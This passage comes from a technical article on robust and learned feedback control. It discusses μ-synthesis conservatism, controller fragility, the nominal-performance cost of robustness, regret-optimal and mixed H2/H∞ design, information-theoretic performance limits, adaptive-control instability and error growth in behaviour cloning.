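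Part of the loss came from how standard D–K iteration models the spring. A spring's stiffness is a real number, but this method treats the error in it as a complex number, which also allows phase shifts that no spring can cause. With 75 per cent uncertainty in the spring, it guaranteed a weight of only 5.3. An extended method, which adds a second set of scalings for real parameters, guaranteed 23.3 for the same carts and range of springs, so treating the error as complex had lost more than three quarters of the achievable guarantee.

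In one of the study's cases, with an uncertain spring and mass, the extended method's search missed a better controller. It reached a weight of 4.28, while the standard method reached 4.43. Any controller that passes the standard test also passes the extended one, because the complex errors include all the real ones, so the extended method could have reached at least 4.43. Its search missed this even though it started from up to three random points for each specification it tried.

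### What if the set is wrong?

A common objection to robust control is that the uncertainty set may leave out the real plant. In NASA's two-input example, this would happen if the engineer ruled out leaks between the channels but the hardware had one. The standard μ test also assumes that the unknown parts do not change over time, so it covers a spring with any fixed stiffness in the range, but not necessarily one whose stiffness varies while the loop is running.

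The set can also be larger than necessary. Vasconcelos and colleagues examined a controller they had designed for a spring and mass known almost exactly. With an actual delay in the actuators, the loop remained stable even when the mass was 45 per cent lower and the spring 65 per cent stiffer than modelled. With the most harmful Δ that the weight allowed, which did not represent a delay, the loop reached the edge of instability when the mass was 10 per cent lower and the spring 15 per cent stiffer. They attribute most of the difference to the conservative model of the delay.

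The first of these results is also a partial answer to the objection. A loop can remain stable when the plant leaves the set, and engineers can check how far beyond the set stability extends. But they can guarantee performance there only by enlarging the set, and the table for the carts shows how much this can worsen performance.

The worst-case criterion can also favour the less useful controller. Near the edge of its stable region, the controller for the known spring still reduced slow disturbances more than the controller for the uncertain spring, but its H∞ norm was worse because of a peak at about 18 rad/s, where the expected disturbances had little power. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore recommend comparing controllers over the whole frequency range.

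### Are optimal robust controllers fragile?

An uncertainty set for the plant does not cover errors in the controller. Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997) argued in *Robust, fragile, or optimal?* that this was a serious omission. They gave examples of H2, H∞ and μ-synthesis controllers whose closed loops became unstable after tiny changes in the controller coefficients. They called such controllers fragile and noted that the loops usually had extremely poor gain and phase margins too.

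The following year, the journal published *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Makila, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998), in which P. M. Makila objected that the problem was well known and the examples badly chosen, and that a different optimisation criterion or implementation would solve the problem. Keel and Bhattacharyya disagreed on every point.

In *Fragility problem revisited*, Moreira and Basilio later recalculated the examples. The most extreme was a μ-synthesis controller for a magnetic suspension. By Keel and Bhattacharyya's measure, it tolerated changes of only 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ per cent, which is close to the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. That measure treats all the coefficients as one vector and divides the length of the smallest destabilising change by the length of the whole vector. The smallest destabilising change altered a coefficient of 1,468 by 80 per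 cent, but the largest coefficient was about 8 × 10¹⁷, so the change was negligible compared with the length of the vector.

Moreira and Basilio instead calculated the largest percentage by which all the coefficients can change at once, in any combination, without making the loop unstable:

| Controller | Tolerance by the original measure | Tolerance for each coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| μ-synthesis, magnetic suspension | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ % | 6.6% |
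| H∞, minimising a weighted T | 1.2% | 4.3% |
| Maximum upper gain margin | 0.00002% | 0.04% |
| First-order, not optimised | 7.2% | 11.2% |

One controller remained fragile. Its designers had maximised the upper gain margin for the plant (s − 1)/((s − 2)(s + 1)), reaching 3.5. This loop is stable only if its Nyquist plot circles −1 twice, and moving the plot away from −1 on one side brought it closer on the other. As a result, a 0.08 per cent drop in gain made the loop unstable. Moreira and Basilio point out that the published coefficients contained a calculation error, but the corrected controller still tolerated changes of only 0.14 per cent.

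They then minimised the peak of |S| for the same plant. The new controller tolerated changes of 14 per cent in every coefficient, more than the unoptimised one did. The loop remained stable for gains between 0.75 and 1.5 times the nominal value and had a phase margin of 19 degrees. These margins are modest because the plant has an unstable pole at p = 2 and a right-half-plane zero at z = 1. For any controller, the peak of |S| is therefore at least (z + p)/|z − p| = 3. The new controller comes very close to this bound.

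The recalculation supports Makila on the choice of criterion. A robust controller doesn't have to be fragile, since a better criterion removed most of the fragility in the worst example. But Keel and Bhattacharyya were right that an optimal controller can be useless in practice. In a single loop, a controller gain that is 0.1 per cent too low has the same effect as a plant gain that is 0.1 per cent too low, so a specification that allowed for small errors in the plant's gain in both directions would have excluded the fragile design. Its designers had protected the loop only against increases in gain, and the optimisation removed almost all of its tolerance for decreases.

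## How much nominal performance does robustness cost?

Engineers usually need a computer to calculate the price of robustness, which is the rise in nominal cost. For a plant with a single state, they can calculate it by hand, and the result shows the same pattern as in larger plants.

### A plant with one state

At each time step the state changes from x to x′ = x + u + w, where u is the control action and w is random noise with variance 1. The cost of a step is x² + u², and the controller is u = −kx. Substituting this gives x′ = (1 − k)x + w, so the variance of x settles at 1/(1 − (1 − k)²) and the nominal cost is

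(1 + k²)/(1 − (1 − k)²).

For the worst case, compare the energy of x and u with the energy of the disturbance. When k is at most 1, the most harmful disturbance is a constant push. It holds x at w/k and u at −w, so the squared worst-case gain is

1 + 1/k².

| k | Nominal cost | Squared worst-case gain | Rise in nominal cost | Fall in worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.618 | 1.618 | 3.62 | none | none |
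| 0.667 | 1.625 | 3.25 | 0.4% | 10% |
| 0.884 | 1.81 | 2.28 | 12% | 37% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 24% | 45% |

The first row is the LQR controller and the last is the H∞ optimum. With k = 1, the controller cancels the whole deviation in one step. This lowers the variance of x from 1.17 to 1 but raises the average squared control effort from 0.45 to 1.

The first 10 per cent reduction in the worst case worsens nominal performance by 0.4 per cent. Raising k from 0.884 to 1 worsens nominal performance by another 12 percentage points and improves the worst case by only 8.

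### Why the first improvement is cheap

The slope of the nominal cost is zero at its minimum, so a small change in k raises the cost only in proportion to the square of the change. The worst-case gain has no minimum at that point, so a small change in the right direction lowers it in direct proportion to the change.

For the one-state plant, the rise in nominal cost is exactly

2.618·(k − 0.618)²/(1 − (1 − k)²).

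Raising k by 0.01 lowers the squared worst-case gain by about 2.3 per cent and reduces nominal performance by 0.02 per cent. Raising it by 0.02 roughly doubles the improvement in squared worst-case gain and quadruples the loss in nominal performance.

The argument requires only that the nominal cost function be smooth, that the optimum not lie at the edge of what the hardware allows, and that the worst case still have room for improvement. But it applies only to small changes, so it doesn't limit how much nominal performance is lost when a requirement forces the design far from the nominal optimum. Some requirements are impossible to meet, such as the phase margin specified for the X-29.

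How soon robustness raises the nominal cost depends on the plant. Suppose the actuator has strength b, so that x′ = x + bu + w. The most robust controller still cancels the whole deviation in one step, which takes an action of size x/b and gives a nominal cost of 1 + 1/b².

| Actuator strength b | Lowest nominal cost | Price of a 10% better worst case | Price of the most robust controller |
|---|---|---|---|
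| 1 | 1.62 | 0.4% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 2.56 | 0.5% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 10.5 | 0.6% | 860% |

The first improvement reduces nominal performance about as much with a weak actuator as with a strong one. But full robustness raises the weak actuator's nominal cost almost tenfold, even though it improves the worst case by only about half in every row.

### Bounds for larger plants

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, derived bounds on the price for plants with many states. They borrowed their approach from adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on inputs altered to mislead it. The disturbance has a random part, w, and a part δ that an imaginary adversary chooses to do as much harm as possible. This gives three costs:

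- The nominal cost, which LQG minimises, includes only the random noise.
- The robust cost is the cost with an adversary of limited average power and no random noise. H∞ control minimises it.
- The adversarial cost includes both. The adversary sees the noise up to the present but not in the future.

To minimise the adversarial cost, Lee and colleagues first solve an easier problem in which the adversary has no power limit but pays γ² for each unit of energy it uses. A very large γ makes attacks too expensive, and the solution is the nominal controller. Lowering γ makes the controller more cautious. In the one-state plant, the solution satisfies

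k² + k = γ²/(γ² − 1),

and the four controllers in the first table correspond to γ² = ∞, 10, 2.5 and 2.

When the controller measures the full state, the price lies between two bounds:

c₁·σ²η²/γ⁴ ≤ price ≤ c₂·σ²/(νγ⁴).

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and c₁ and c₂ depend on other properties of the plant. Both bounds hold only when γ is large enough, and both shrink as 1/γ⁴. In the one-state plant, raising γ² from 10 to 20 lowers the loss of nominal performance from 0.43 to 0.10 per cent, slightly more than the fourfold drop implied by the 1/γ⁴ scaling.

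The proof generalises the flat-optimum argument. Let F* be the nominal controller's matrix of gains and F the robust one's. The price is exactly

Tr[Σ(F − F*)ᵀ(R + BᵀP*B)(F − F*)],

where Σ is the covariance of the state under the robust controller, P* is the solution of the LQR Riccati equation, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. The price therefore depends on the square of the change in the gains.

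The size of that change follows from the adversary's best attack, which pushes the state further in the direction it is already heading and so acts like a small change in the plant. In the one-state plant with γ² = 10, the attack in effect changes the dynamics from x′ = x + u to x′ = 1.2(x + u). The change in the plant shrinks as 1/γ², so the change in the gains does too, and its square shrinks as 1/γ⁴.

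### Which plants pay much and which pay little

The quantities ν and η come from controllability gramians. For the plant x′ = Ax + Bu, the gramian is the matrix

W = BBᵀ + ABBᵀAᵀ + A²BBᵀ(A²)ᵀ + …

It measures how far a given amount of control energy can move the state in each direction. Its smallest singular value, ν, corresponds to the direction in which the state is hardest to move. If the actuators can barely influence some part of the plant, ν is close to zero and the upper bound is large.

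For η, the inputs are the disturbances instead of the control signals, and the plant already has its nominal controller. When η is large, disturbances can build up a large motion despite the controller. The lower bound is then large too, so such a plant must give up a lot of nominal performance to be robust. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on the same problem, calls this second matrix a "disturbability gramian".

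Robustness greatly reduces a plant's nominal performance if some part of the plant is hard for its actuators to move, or if disturbances accumulate in it instead of dying out quickly. Otherwise, the reduction is small.

The same holds for estimating the state from noisy measurements, with the observability gramian replacing the controllability gramian. The observability gramian measures how strongly the sensors respond to motion in each direction. If they respond only weakly to motion in some direction, a robust estimator can be much less accurate than the Kalman filter under nominal conditions.

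The bounds predict trends in the loss of nominal performance better than they predict its size. Lee and colleagues tested them on an estimation problem with one state and one sensor, at γ = 4, and weakened the sensor step by step. The true loss rose, and the lower bound followed it closely. The upper bound rose too, but was several orders of magnitude too high. The bounds compare controllers at a fixed penalty γ² on the adversary's energy. Lee and colleagues conjecture that the loss depends on the plant in the same way when the adversary instead has a fixed power limit, and their experiments support this.

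### When poor control and poor sensing combine

The experiments used a plant with two states, analogous to position and velocity. The control signal acts only on the velocity, which changes the position by a fraction ρ at each step. When ρ is small, the controller can hardly move the position, and a sensor that measures only the position gives very little information about the velocity. Reducing ρ from 1 to 0.15 lowers the smallest singular value of the two-step gramian from 0.38 to 0.011.

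Lee and colleagues varied the adversary's power limit from 0 to 0.1 and plotted nominal cost against adversarial cost for three tasks: control with both states measured, estimation alone, and control from the noisy position sensor. In all three, a smaller ρ widened the gap between the nominal and the robust design. The third task compounded the difficulties of control and estimation because the controller both acted and got its information through the same weak connection.

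Increasing ρ improved performance on both control tasks only up to some value. Beyond that, performance worsened because a strong connection also carries disturbances from the velocity to the position.

#### Balancing a pole by camera

The next test used a 1-metre pole on a cart, with the pole weighing a tenth as much as the cart. A camera measures only the horizontal position of one point on the pole, at height ℓ₀, which depends on both the cart's position and the pole's tilt. A lower point gives less information about the tilt, and using one made the trade-off steeper.

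Part of this penalty binds every controller. With these dimensions, the plant has an unstable pole at about 3.2 per second, and lowering the observed point moves its right-half-plane zero closer to that pole. The formula (z + p)/|z − p| then gives the smallest possible peak of the sensitivity function S:

| Height of observed point ℓ₀ | Zero z | Smallest peak of \|S\| |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 m | 14.0 | 1.6 |
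| 0.90 m | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.85 m | 8.1 | 2.3 |

Lee and colleagues designed their controllers on a linear model of the pole and then simulated them on the full nonlinear equations for the same three heights. The only disturbance was random noise with a standard deviation of 0.002. Even without an adversary, the robust controller had a much lower cost than LQG at every height, and its advantage grew as the observed point moved down.

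This is consistent with the theory, because LQG is optimal only on the linear model. The simulated pole differed slightly from that model, and the mismatch hurt LQG's performance more than caution hurt the robust controller's. A robust controller that performs worse than LQG in calculations on the model can therefore perform better on a plant that differs from it.

### Accuracy against robustness in a learned sensor

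Cameras raise a further problem when software must learn to turn images into positions. The engineer estimates the size of the position errors from the training images, but the errors can be larger in use. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) examined this problem for a vehicle that locates itself by camera. In a driving simulator, the position errors were distributed differently in rain than in clear weather.

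They considered filters that, like the Kalman filter, correct their predictions with a constant gain K. They defined sensitivity as the rate at which a filter's mean-square error rises with the variance of the sensor noise. They proved that, among the filters that are least sensitive for their level of accuracy, lower sensitivity always comes with higher error under nominal conditions. The Kalman filter is the most accurate of these and the most sensitive. A filter that ignores the sensor is at the other extreme, because its error doesn't depend on sensor noise.

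The title of the paper is stronger than the theorem, because the price is again small at first. Take the stable plant x′ = 0.9x + w with a sensor that measures x, and let both noises have variance 1:

| Filter gain K | Mean-square error, noise as modelled | Mean-square error, five times the noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.597 (Kalman) | 0.597 | 2.24 |
| 0.55 | 0.604 | 2.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.734 | 1.64 |
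| 0 | 5.26 | 5.26 |

Reducing the gain to 0.55 lowers accuracy by 1 per cent and the error under heavy noise by 8 per cent. Reducing it to 0.4 lowers accuracy by 23 per cent and that error by 27 per cent. The proof in the paper implies the same pattern in general. Under its conditions for the best filter, the marginal reduction in sensitivity per unit of accuracy lost grows without limit as the filter approaches the Kalman filter.

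Al Makdah and colleagues then used the filters to steer the simulated vehicle along a path. The controller with the Kalman filter followed the path more closely when the noise variance was 0.1, as modelled, but the controller with a robust filter did better when the variance was 2.5. They also tested six filters on the errors from the driving simulator, which don't follow a bell curve, and the most accurate filter was still the most sensitive.

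The theorem covers only the average effect of larger noise on filters with a constant gain. Larger noise cannot make a stable filter unstable, so the theorem doesn't cover the kind of failure in Doyle's LQG example. It also doesn't apply to a filter that measures the noise level during operation and adjusts its gain. Such a filter could be accurate when noise is low and become more cautious as it rises.

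### Designs between the two extremes

Engineers have several ways to choose a controller between the nominal optimum and the H∞ optimum, each with a different definition of a good compromise.

#### Risk-sensitive control

A risk-sensitive controller minimises the average of an exponential of the total cost, exp(θ·cost/2), instead of the average cost. The exponential gives extra weight to runs that go badly, and θ sets how much. As θ approaches zero, the controller approaches the nominal optimum. *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (2019) treats this method as a special case of mixed H2/H∞ control.

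When the controller measures the full state, the risk-sensitive controller is the same one that Lee and colleagues obtain with γ² = 1/θ. In the one-state plant, k is 0.667 at θ = 0.1 and 0.884 at θ = 0.4. If θ is above 0.5, the average is infinite whatever the controller does, because rare large disturbances dominate it. This limits how much caution the designer can express through θ.

#### Regret-optimal control

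An H∞ controller is designed to protect most strongly against the disturbances that do the most harm, even if no controller could prevent some of that harm. *Regret-Optimal LQR Control* (Sabag, Lale and colleagues, 2021) instead compares the controller with a clairvoyant one that has access to all future disturbances. The regret-optimal controller minimises the regret, which is the largest difference between the two controllers' costs for any disturbance of unit energy.

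For the one-state plant, their formulas give the following values:

| Controller | Nominal cost | Squared worst-case gain | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQR, k = 0.618 | 1.618 | 3.62 | 2.62 |
| k = 0.884 | 1.81 | 2.28 | 1.49 |
| Regret-optimal | 1.82 | 2.37 | 1.37 |
| H∞, k = 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.80 |

The regret-optimal controller lies between the LQR and H∞ controllers on both costs. But the simple controller with k = 0.884 is slightly better on both, so minimising regret doesn't necessarily give the most robustness for a given loss of nominal performance. Minimising regret instead protects against doing badly when a good result was possible.

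Sabag and colleagues report that the method generally brings the average and worst-case costs close to their optimal values at the same time. Their results for three standard test models are more mixed:

| Model | Average cost, as a multiple of the minimum: regret-optimal | Same: H∞ | Worst-case cost below that of the H2 design: regret-optimal | Same: H∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1.17 | 88 | 16% | 19% |
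| Chemical reactor | 13 | 17 | 64% | 70% |
| Helicopter | 66 | 120 | 48% | 58% |

For the aircraft, the method achieves most of the available robustness with a small fraction of the H∞ controller's loss in nominal performance. For the helicopter and the reactor, its average cost is far above the minimum, though still lower than the H∞ controller's.

In a simulation of a Boeing 747, the best controller depended on the disturbance. The H2 controller did best in pure random noise, the regret-optimal controller did best when the researchers added a small constant push, and the H∞ controller did best when they doubled that push. In a similar comparison on a Boeing 747 model in 2022, Lee and colleagues found that their adversarially robust controller came close to H2 in random noise and beat the H2, H∞ and mixed designs when the average disturbance drifted slowly.

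Later work made regret-based design more practical. *Regret-Optimal Control under Partial Observability* (2023) extends the method to controllers that see only noisy measurements of part of the state. *Robust Regret Optimal Control* (2023) shows that a controller meets a given regret limit exactly when a rescaled closed loop is stable and has an H∞ norm below 1, so engineers can use existing H∞ methods to find such a controller.

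#### Mixed H2/H∞ control

The mixed method minimizes the nominal performance lost to a given robustness requirement. The designer sets a limit on the H∞ norm and looks for the controller with the lowest H2 norm that meets it. The two norms can refer to different outputs, as in *Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control* (2026), so a designer can demand robustness in one part of the plant and good average performance in another.

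The optimal controller is hard to compute. Alexandre Megretski proved in 1994 that it has infinitely many internal states whenever the limit makes a difference, so for decades engineers used approximations or minimised an upper bound on the H2 norm. His result also means that the two middle rows of the first table slightly overstate the performance lost to robustness, because a controller with memory can do better than a constant k.

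*Optimal Infinite-Horizon Mixed H2/H∞ Control* (Malik, Kargin and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact solution for controllers that can observe past and current disturbances. At most frequencies the optimal controller behaves much like the H2 controller, but it holds the response at the H∞ limit where the response would otherwise exceed it. The optimal controller is still infinitely complex, but a simpler approximation comes very close. For an aircraft model with a limit of 60, a sixth-order approximation reached an H∞ norm of 60.07 with the same H2 norm as the optimum.

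Their results for the aircraft and a chemical reactor are:

| Controller | Aircraft: H2 norm | Aircraft: H∞ norm | Reactor: H2 norm | Reactor: H∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2 optimum | 54.28 | 81.31 | 6.06 | 14.01 |
| Mixed, looser limit | 54.94 | 68 | 6.17 | 12 |
| Mixed, tighter limit | 57.92 | 60 | 9.2 | 10 |
| H∞ optimum | 58.94 | 58.94 | 9.94 | 9.94 |

Both plants initially gain robustness with little loss of nominal performance. The looser limit lowers the aircraft's H∞ norm by 16 per cent and raises its H2 norm by 1.2 per cent. For the reactor, the figures are 14 per cent and 1.8 per cent.

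After that, the plants differ. The most robust controller for the aircraft raises the H2 norm by only 9 per cent. For the reactor, the increase is 1.8 per cent at a limit of 12 and 52 per cent at a limit of 10. The mixed controller has the lowest H2 norm that any linear controller with the same information can achieve at that limit, so a better design method cannot reduce the increase. The engineer can accept a limit nearer to 12 or change the reactor's hardware.

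## Which of these results still hold when the controller is learned?

The bounds for the aircraft and the reactor apply to linear controllers designed for an exact model. A learned policy is usually a neural network, a nonlinear function whose adjustable numbers (weights) come from training. This puts four assumptions behind the earlier results in doubt: the loop is linear, it does not change over time, the engineer knows the uncertainty set, and someone can write down the cost function.

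### What replaces the four assumptions

A nonlinear loop does not turn one sine wave into another, so it has no sensitivity function in the usual sense. Bode's integral still applies for small disturbances, because a smooth policy with fixed weights is almost linear near an operating point and the linearised loop keeps the plant's unstable poles. A neural network that balances a stick therefore faces Stein's limit for small wobbles, just as a person does.

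For large movements, theorists use incremental stability, which means that any two trajectories of the closed loop approach each other. *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran, 2025) rewards a policy during training for shrinking the distance between trajectories. The aim is to keep that distance below C·e^(−λt) times its initial value, where C allows for some overshoot. Incremental stability replaces linear stability here, but it has no conserved area like the one in Bode's integral. The small-gain theorem still holds as a sufficient test for stability, because it depends only on the sizes of signals.

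A policy that keeps training while it operates also violates the second assumption. An engineer can measure the margins for the current weights, but the next update may change those margins.

The uncertainty set now has to come from data. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, compare how different methods describe their own errors and what guarantees can follow:

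| Method | Description of the error | Possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression on plant data | Bounds on the model's coefficients | Stability and safety limits for every model within the bounds |
| Gaussian process (a model that gives a probability range for each prediction) | The probability range | Safety limits hold with a stated probability |
| Imitation of an existing controller | The policy's approximation error | Safety limits hold if the margins cover the error |
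| Model-free reinforcement learning | None | None intrinsic |

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Model-free methods don't build a model of the plant, so they have no model to define an uncertainty set around. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, a 2026 survey, reports that most methods for delayed systems also lack formal stability guarantees.

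*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) explains that in LQR the expected future cost falls at every step under the optimal controller, so an optimal controller is also stable. Reinforcement learning replaces the cost with a reward, and usually multiplies a reward or cost t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. An optimal policy can then be unstable. For the plant x′ = 1.5x + u with the cost 0.1x² + u², the optimal policy at γ = 0.9 shrinks x to 0.68 of its value at each step. At γ = 0.5, the optimal policy lets x grow by 13 per cent at every step. Developers normally choose a γ close to 1, but stability then depends on that choice. For most learned policies, nobody can compute the nominal optimum, so the performance lost to robustness is unknown.

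### Limits that bind every causal controller

One version of Bode's theorem does not require the controller to be linear. *Fundamental Limitations of Performance in the Presence of Finite Capacity Feedback* (Martins and Dahleh, 2005) assumes a linear plant but allows any causal controller, meaning one that uses only present and past measurements. The controller can be nonlinear, random or time-varying, and it can receive its measurements over a digital link.

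Let d be the disturbance and e the plant's actual input, which is the control signal plus d. Define S(ω) as the square root of the power of e at frequency ω divided by the power of d. For a linear loop this is the usual |S|. Time runs in steps, and each unstable mode grows by a factor |λᵢ| > 1 per step. Then

(1/2π) ∫ log₂ S(ω) dω ≥ Σ log₂|λᵢ|,

where the integral runs from −π to π. Bode's equation has become an inequality, so a nonlinear controller can do worse than Bode's total but never better.

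The proof replaces contour integrals with entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits:

1. The controller acts on the past, so it cannot cancel the unpredictable part of the present disturbance. The signal e is therefore at least as unpredictable as d.
2. If a mode doubles at each step, any error in the controller's knowledge of the initial state doubles too. To keep the plant stable, e must carry one more bit about that state at every step. In general this adds Σ log₂|λᵢ| bits per step to its entropy.
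3. Among signals with a given power spectrum, Gaussian noise has the highest entropy. The spectrum of e must therefore be large enough to hold all this entropy, which gives the integral.

No step depends on how the controller computes its output, so the limit covers a neural network of any size.

The second step also sets a minimum flow of information, one bit for every doubling of the error. The X-29's pitching error doubled every 0.12 seconds, so its controller needed at least 8.7 bits of information per second about the aircraft's motion. Martins and Dahleh show that if the link carries C bits per step, the negative part of the integral can be no lower than Σ log₂|λᵢ| − C. With a mode that doubles at each step and a link that carries 1.5 bits per step, half a bit per step is left for reducing disturbances. If the controller uses all of it in a quarter of the frequency range, it can reduce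 disturbances there to a quarter of their size on average.

Only advance information relaxes the limit. In *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information*, Martins, Dahleh and Doyle (2007) study a controller that receives a signal about a disturbance before it arrives. This preview reduces the lower bound by at most the number of bits it carries per step. A network with a camera pointed at oncoming gusts can therefore outperform the best controller without one, but improving the network without adding such a sensor cannot beat the original limit. Martins and colleagues also caution that, for a nonlinear controller, S depends on which disturbance occurs and is defined only if the statistics of the signals become steady. Otherwise, only the entropy result holds.

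*Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Fang and Zhu, 2020) uses the same reasoning to derive a minimum size for e. For independent Gaussian disturbances with standard deviation σ, the root-mean-square value of e is at least σ times the product of the unstable |λᵢ|. For the plant x′ = 2x + e, the rule u = −1.5x reaches this minimum of 2σ with a single multiplication, so training cannot lower that value. The paper also derives a lower bound on the plant's output from the plant's counterparts of right-half-plane zeros.

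The unstable modes enter the bound only if the plant is linear. Fang and Zhu's earlier paper, *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control* (2019), allows any causal plant and any causal controller, and explicitly applies the result to machine learning. Its bound is weaker. The error can be no smaller than the part of the disturbance that cannot be predicted from the disturbance's own past.

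A delay imposes a floor by causality alone. Suppose x′ = λx + u + w, where w is noise with variance 1, and each measurement of x arrives n steps late. The controller cannot yet have responded to the latest noise, so the variance of x is at least

1 + λ² + λ⁴ + … + λ^(2n).

Delay is much more harmful when the plant is unstable. If λ is 1.2 and n is 5, the root-mean-square error is at least 4.2 for any controller. If λ is 0.8, the lower bound is only 1.6, and it never exceeds 1.7 however long the delay.

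These theorems limit an average over all frequencies. Stein's stricter limit on the peak also depends on the available bandwidth, which learning might raise. For example, flight data might show how the X-29's fuselage bends at each fuel load, although its actuators would be no faster. A more detailed model doesn't automatically help. *Feedback control of vortex shedding using data-driven modelling* (2026) describes controllers for the swirls that form behind an obstacle in a flow, based on models with 8, 11, 15 or 18 components. The two largest models included fast motions that the smaller ones omitted. Controllers designed to suppress these motions amplified disturbances over a broad range of other frequencies, and the loops became increasingly unstable.

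LQG's fragility also persists when the controller is learned. With a linear plant, Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, the LQG controller is optimal among all causal controllers, including nonlinear ones. A network trained perfectly on Doyle's model would therefore reproduce the LQG controller, including its 1 per cent gain margin. In practice, training stops short of the optimum, and a varied simulator would change the problem, but neither guarantees robustness. Plants like Doyle's can also be hard to learn from. *How are policy gradient methods affected by the limits of control?* (2022) shows that policy gradient methods, which use trials to estimate which policy changes would lower the cost, can produce arbitrarily noisy estimates when the control signal only weakly affects the measurements. This is true for any kind of policy.

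### Does a model learned from data need a robust controller?

Suppose an engineer estimates a linear model from measurements. In the certainty-equivalent approach, the engineer designs the controller as if the estimate were exact. In the robust approach, the engineer bounds the estimation error and designs one controller for every model within the bound. Sarah Dean and colleagues developed a robust method for LQR whose cost exceeds the true optimum by an amount proportional to the model error.

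Horia Mania and colleagues then showed, in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019), that the simpler approach does better once the estimate is good. For both LQR and LQG, its cost rises in proportion to the square of the error, again because the cost is flat near the optimum. In the one-state plant x′ = x + u + w, an engineer who believes that x grows by 10 per cent per step chooses k = 0.70 instead of 0.62, which raises the nominal cost by 1.3 per cent. Halving the error cuts the loss to 0.3 per cent. Model errors typically shrink as 1/√N, so the loss shrinks roughly as 1/N. According to *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022), no strategy can do better by more than a constant factor.

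The square does not protect against large errors. With k = 0.62, the loop is unstable if x actually grows by more than 62 per cent per step. Robust design over a set that included such growth would have produced a larger k or shown that no controller could meet the requirement.

The amount of data needed therefore depends on the margins of the nominal design. In Doyle's LQG example, the engineer must know the actuator's strength to within 1 per cent, which takes about a hundred times as many measurements as a design that tolerates a 10 per cent error. The robust design's loss of performance is worth accepting while data are scarce, and an engineer can reduce it by collecting more. But more data about the current plant do not protect against later changes in it.

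### When adaptation destabilises the loop

Adaptive controllers, which adjust their own gains during operation, are an early form of learned control. Vernade and colleagues describe the optimism that followed the first ones in the 1960s, when engineers tried them on high-performance aircraft and industrial plants. By about 1980, theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable for systems with unknown coefficients.

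In 1982 Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein showed how little those proofs covered. Their controller assumed the plant 2/(s + 1), and its task was to make the loop respond like 3/(s + 3), which takes a feedback gain of 1. The real plant had an additional fast, well-damped lag:

P(s) = 2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

A fixed gain of 1 works well here, because the loop stays stable for any gain up to 17. But the adaptive rule changes the gain at a rate proportional to the tracking error times the output. A small, steady sine-wave disturbance appears in both factors, so their product is positive on average and the gain keeps rising. The output looks normal for a long time, but the loop becomes unstable once the gain passes 17.

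The proofs were correct for their uncertainty set, which included every value of the coefficients but excluded extra lag and persistent disturbances. Later designs stop adapting when the error is no larger than the expected noise, or continually pull the gain back towards a safe value. Both remedies give up the perfect tracking that the original designs were proved to achieve under ideal conditions.

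Any system that updates itself from its own errors can fail in this way. A test before deployment measures the initial gains, but the danger comes from the gains that later updates produce. A fixed policy, such as a network with frozen weights, cannot drift like this.

### Imitating an expert

Many robots learn by behaviour cloning, in which a developer trains a policy to reproduce an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. Small mistakes take the robot into situations that the recordings don't contain, where it makes larger mistakes. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, a 2026 paper, recounts the classic analysis by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, in which the expected total error grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose a policy has a 0.1 per cent chance of a mistake at each of 100 steps and never recovers from one. It then spends about 5 steps off course on average, compared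 with 0.1 if it recovered immediately.

In physical control, the error can grow much faster. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs tasks in which the error during use exceeds the error on the demonstrations by a factor of at least 1.05^H after H steps, up to a ceiling. For 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 130. The plant is stable both on its own and under the expert's control, and the result holds for every smooth, memoryless policy whose randomness does not depend on the state.

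In a simplified example, one plant is x′ = 0.5x + u, and its expert uses u = −x. Another is x′ = −0.5x + u, and its expert uses u = x. Each plant is stable with its own expert and with no control. But using the second expert's rule in the first plant gives x′ = 1.5x, which enlarges an error 58-fold in ten steps. In the constructed tasks, the demonstrations contain too little information to identify the plant. Doing nothing would be safe in either plant but would match the expert's recorded actions badly.

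One remedy is to use feedback less often. Robot policies commonly predict a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, and carry it out without using new measurements. If the learner in the example copies the second expert's actions in chunks of four steps, each chunk multiplies the error by 0.56, so the same wrong imitation is stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that long enough chunks prevent the error from growing exponentially when the plant is stable without feedback. Many robots satisfy this condition because a fast inner controller already holds the arm at the commanded position.

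Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when the plant may be unstable, no algorithm that learns from expert trajectories alone can avoid exponential growth in error. Better data removes this limit. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions while recording, so that the demonstrations include recoveries. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes an older method, DAgger, which runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the policy reaches, and trains again.

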